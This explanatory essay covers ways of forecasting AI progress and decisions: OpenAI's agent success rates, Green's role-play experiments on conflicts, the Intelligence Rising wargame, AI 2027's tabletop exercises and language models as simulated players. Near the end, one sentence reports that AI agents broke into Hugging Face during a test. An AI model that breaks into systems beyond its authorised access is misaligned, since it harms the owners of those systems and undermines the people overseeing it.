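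Measurement is better, and companies have begun to publish figures that a model can use. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The task lengths are the time a person would need, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains:

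| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are close to what a model of research automation needs, because they come from real work instead of benchmarks. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. If agents were given only these two kinds of job, and the share of monitoring jobs rose from 20% to 50%, their overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

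A modeller must also decide how to extend the trend. After seven more months of the same progress, the success rate on the shorter tasks could be 69%, if it rises by another 23 points, or 92%, if it doubles again. The measurements may also be getting worse as AI improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Weather forecasters, by contrast, got better measurements from satellites and improved instruments.

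Modellers can check their forecasts only every few months, and every check comes from the same history. The superhuman AI researcher will arrive at most once. Intermediate results can reveal errors earlier, as the November surprise did for the project's model, but by then the predicted milestone was perhaps a year away.

The AI Futures Project runs its model many times with different inputs to produce probabilities. Weather services do this too, but they can correct their probabilities using past outcomes, and nobody has enough outcomes to do that for AI. The spread of the runs also doesn't account for the chance that the model's structure is wrong, which Ord and colleagues argued a forecaster must add separately.

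In their reply to titotal, the modellers argue that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. They don't claim that their models match those in physics. People deciding whether to start law school have to assume something about when AGI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it. Explicit assumptions also let other people find mistakes. The bug that titotal's critique exposed was in published code, and Crox could show which of Cotra's inputs had failed because Cotra had listed them all.

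This is a good defence of building the models, and the record partly supports it. Correcting one or two of Cotra's inputs would have produced a far better forecast in 2020. Davidson's forecast from past research efforts can't be corrected this way, since it ignores how capable AI has become. But Crox made his correction five years later, with data Cotra didn't have. In 2020 her readers could see that the software figure was weak, but not whether it was too high or too low.

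For forecasts of AI research over the next year or two, structural models deserve more weight than the history of other technologies, because there are now measurements of the process the models describe. They deserve less weight for forecasts of what happens after AI does most of the research, because those depend on whether r stays above 1, and the only evidence about that comes from years when people did the research.

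## What can role-play and scenario simulation add?

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Whether anyone does will depend on decisions by a handful of companies and governments. A weather simulation uses the equations of physics, but nobody has equations for how Chinese leaders would react if an American company were about to build a superhuman AI. To simulate a decision like that, people or computer programs have to play the decision-makers.

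Role-play results can be hard to believe. In 1999 the New Zealand government split what remained of its state electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private competitor, had its executives play the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because the players behaved so differently from how they thought real companies would. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) quotes a Contact manager as saying that the role-play had been right, "as we were to find out to our cost".

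People are more likely to tell such a story when the role-play's forecast was right. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, therefore tested the method on conflicts that had already ended.

### Acting out real conflicts

Across two studies, Green assembled eight conflicts, three of them from earlier work by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. They ranged from a quarrel over one employee's pay grade to a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates. Green disguised the parties and excluded participants who recognised them. Each description stopped before the decision and came with three to six possible decisions.

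In the nurses' pay dispute, for example, five people played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They each read their role, then the description of the dispute, and began negotiating. If they had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end they marked the decision on the list that matched their own, and Green counted that as the forecast. He calls this method **simulated interaction**.

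Other students read the same material and just picked the likeliest decision. So did a group of game theorists, who study situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combined the results. The figures are the percentage of forecasts that were correct:

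| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steelmaker's investment in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
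| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Nearly all the role-players were students too, so expertise can't explain why they were right twice as often as the students who only read about the conflicts. Acting out the conflicts probably helped because each side had to respond to what the other did, which is hard to imagine alone.

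Combining the role-plays worked even better. The most common outcome matched the real decision in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer matched in three. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what accuracy they expected, their median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulated interaction.

### Analogies against role-play

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) also used eight conflicts, to test forecasts based on similar past cases. Its method, **structured analogies**, is reference class forecasting with a class of one or two cases. An expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then uses a rule to turn the answers into a forecast. An expert on the nurses' dispute might recall a teachers' strike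 that ended in compromise and rate it 7 out of 10, and a doctors' strike that management lost and rate it 4. If the rule is to follow the closest case, the forecast is a compromise.

Structured analogies, which draw on past cases, were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used only their judgement. Role-play did better than both. More experience didn't help the unaided experts, as Green reports in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*. Green (2003) compares all four methods in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*.

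Forecasters rarely apply analogies and simulation to the same problem, so nobody can tell whether a difference in accuracy comes from the method or the problem. By 2005, Green had found no research except his own and Armstrong's that compared the accuracy of reasonable methods for forecasting decisions in conflicts.

The experts did much better when they knew close cases. Among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60% of forecasts were accurate, about the same as for role-play. Some of this may be because conflicts that brought several cases to mind were also easier to predict. But it is consistent with the experience of weather forecasters, who predicted well from past maps when they had a good match. Nobody has direct experience of a government's response to superhuman AI, so the best accuracy analogies could achieve there is probably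 closer to the 46% than to 60%, and may be lower still.

A structured procedure also doesn't prevent a bad choice of cases. Green and Armstrong later applied their procedure to what they called the global warming alarm movement, a description that already leads the search towards other alarms. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed".

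### How much the experiments prove

Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. That is a small sample, but if the two methods were equally good, this result would occur about once in 256 tries. The choice of conflicts is a larger worry, because Green picked ones he could get information about, and nobody knows how typical they are.

He also left out a ninth conflict, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The game theorists were right 84% of the time on it and the role-players 76%. Green accepted Armstrong's argument that the case involved no interaction, because the consumers on the other side were absent. That is a fair reason, and including the case would change the averages only to 37% for game theorists and 63% for role-players. But the case suggests that role-play has little advantage when one party decides alone.

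The game theorists' forecasts may not reflect what game theory can do. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first approached took part. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green saw no evidence that they had built formal models. His results are therefore weak evidence against work such as Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which models a race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions.

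Some of the real decisions were also hard to classify. In three conflicts, most of a five-person panel thought no listed option fully matched what had happened. Green had the panel rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6, those from the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking of the methods didn't depend on requiring an exact match.

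The lists of options are a more serious problem for applying the method to AI. For six of the eight conflicts, researchers wrote the list after the conflict was over, when they could make sure it included the real decision. The players also started from an accurate description of a dispute that was already under way. A forecaster thinking about AI in 2030 has neither a reliable description nor a complete list.

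Green's players also had to predict only one decision. If a forecast depends on five decisions in a row, and role-play has an independent 62% chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right about 9% of the time. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* adds that role-play predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to a large change, but AI development involves many more parties.

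### Intelligence Rising

Games about AI simulate such long sequences anyway. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which players compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

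There are four teams, typically the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and decides which AI research to pursue. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and they can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's money and military, cyber and political power. Dice settle some outcomes.

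Teams often stole AI models or research secrets, and a team that thought it was winning could lose its lead in the last turn because it had neglected security. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one party cheated. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. The games that ended well nearly always involved cooperation between rivals, and sometimes an earlier pause in development.

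The games' facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement that the losing side will keep its autonomy. Otherwise, a government that is behind may see its rival's AI as a threat to its existence and attack first. The best argument for such games is that players discovered this problem by trying to win, without needing a past case of it.

### Why a recurring path is not a probability

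If 30 of 43 games ended in conflict, that 70% would be the rate of conflict in the game, not the chance of conflict in the real world. Suppose the designers decide that an advanced AI turns out safe on a roll of 4 or more with an ordinary die. It will then be safe in half of the games that get that far. If they change the rule to 3 or more, it will be safe in two thirds of them, although nothing about real AI has changed.

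The designers of Intelligence Rising built some of its lessons into the game. They made companies race ahead of governments unless governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments usually fell behind. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which may have encouraged cheating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up its lessons, and that they exchanged ideas along the way.

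The players were also unrepresentative of decision-makers. Most were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many already worried about AI. They tended to play the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. That could be a real insight, but it could also reflect Westerners' guesses about how Chinese leaders think.

These shared influences also make 43 games worth fewer than 43. If the outcomes of any two games have a correlation of ρ, then

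equivalent number of independent games = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between game outcomes (ρ) is a modest 0.2, 43 games provide about as much information as 4.6 independent games, and even an unlimited number would provide only as much as 5. Nobody has measured ρ for these games. More games with the same rules and similar players would give a more precise estimate of how the game tends to end, but real events could still turn out differently.

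A game can also leave out things that turn out to matter. Intelligence Rising concentrated on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but startups went on to build many of the most innovative AI products. The game's pace of AI progress proved surprisingly realistic, though this was luck and not a result of the play. The designers had made it faster than they expected real progress to be, partly to unsettle the players and partly so that international politics would still look familiar by the end.

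### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the exercises, people act as governments, companies and other parties while events unfold. The project presents the scenario as a best guess, not as a base rate.

Exercises like these can expose gaps in a story, such as a government that does nothing while a company builds something it would surely try to control. The scenario's dates came mainly from the project's numerical models, not from the exercises. The scenario's good record on the pace of AI progress also doesn't show that the exercises predicted political decisions well.

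The project has since used scenarios to test policies, which is useful even if none of the scenarios comes true. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals for handling advanced AI show serious flaws when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. For a proposal that companies should pause when a model shows dangerous abilities, the writer has to decide who tests the model, what happens if the company disputes the result, and what its competitors do during the pause. If every version of the story depends on a company reporting itself while its rivals catch up, the proposal needs more work.

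### Language models as players

Role-play with human participants is slow. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including the time to write the description. Language models could play the same conflict thousands of times for much less. Whether this is worth doing depends on how closely the models behave like the people they stand in for.

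*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. A player scores more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both betray. Against 240 classical strategies, the models did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. But when the researchers switched the opponent's strategy halfway through, the models adapted more slowly than people did. This difference is worrying if the aim is to simulate how governments respond to a sudden change.

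*WGSR-Bench* (2025) used wargames to compare three language models with three groups of people on strategic reasoning, including how well they understood an opponent. The professional group scored 85.7, and even the weakest human group scored nearly 29 points higher than the best model, DeepSeek R1. The people's scores also varied less from task to task. Models have improved a lot since early 2025, so the gap in skill has probably narrowed or disappeared. But a model that plays better than a defence minister may be worse at predicting what the minister will do, since it won't make the same mistakes.

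Similarity between the models is another problem. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared people's and models' estimates of the payoffs of various games. Models that answered without extended reasoning resembled each other more than they resembled people. Reasoning models were generally closer to people but still differed from them on some games.

This matters for simulated populations, in which a researcher has many copies of a model play voters, consumers or officials. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, a thousand simulated voters give about as much information as five independent ones, by the same formula used for repeated games. Giving each copy a different age, job and political party makes the answers more varied but doesn't remove errors that come from the model they share.

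Models can also replace the facilitator, which makes it easier to repeat a game under the same rulings. Those rulings may still be biased. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the traditional practices of wargame umpires to AI systems that judge and grade. It cites a proposal to use a panel of different models instead of a single judge.

None of these studies tested whether models playing the parties to a real conflict would reach the same decision as the real parties. Someone could repeat Green's experiment with models, but disguising the conflicts would be harder, because a model has probably read about the Euphrates dispute of 1975, which a student is unlikely to know about. A fair test would use conflicts that ended after the model's training.

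Language models are more convincing when they play AI systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were real models acting during a test, so the test was closer to an observation than a role-play.

### Getting probabilities from play

Forecasters could check probabilities from role-play the same way they would check those from a weather ensemble. They would run, say, ten role-plays of a decision due within months, such as whether a company will delay a release, and publish the share that ended each way. After repeating this for many decisions, they would compare the forecasts with what happened.

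This would take many conflicts, because with 25 forecasts of 60%, chance alone would typically move the share that came true by about 10 percentage points. Green used eight conflicts in total, and the AI games have no published record of this kind. Even a good record on ordinary decisions would be only indirect evidence about the first treaty on superhuman AI, or the first attack to stop a rival from building it.

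Role-play can inform decisions that don't need a precise probability. A company that sees players repeatedly steal AI models in games can improve its security, which is worth doing whether the real chance of theft is 10% or 60%. An insurer couldn't use the same games to set a premium, because that requires a more precise estimate of the chance of theft.
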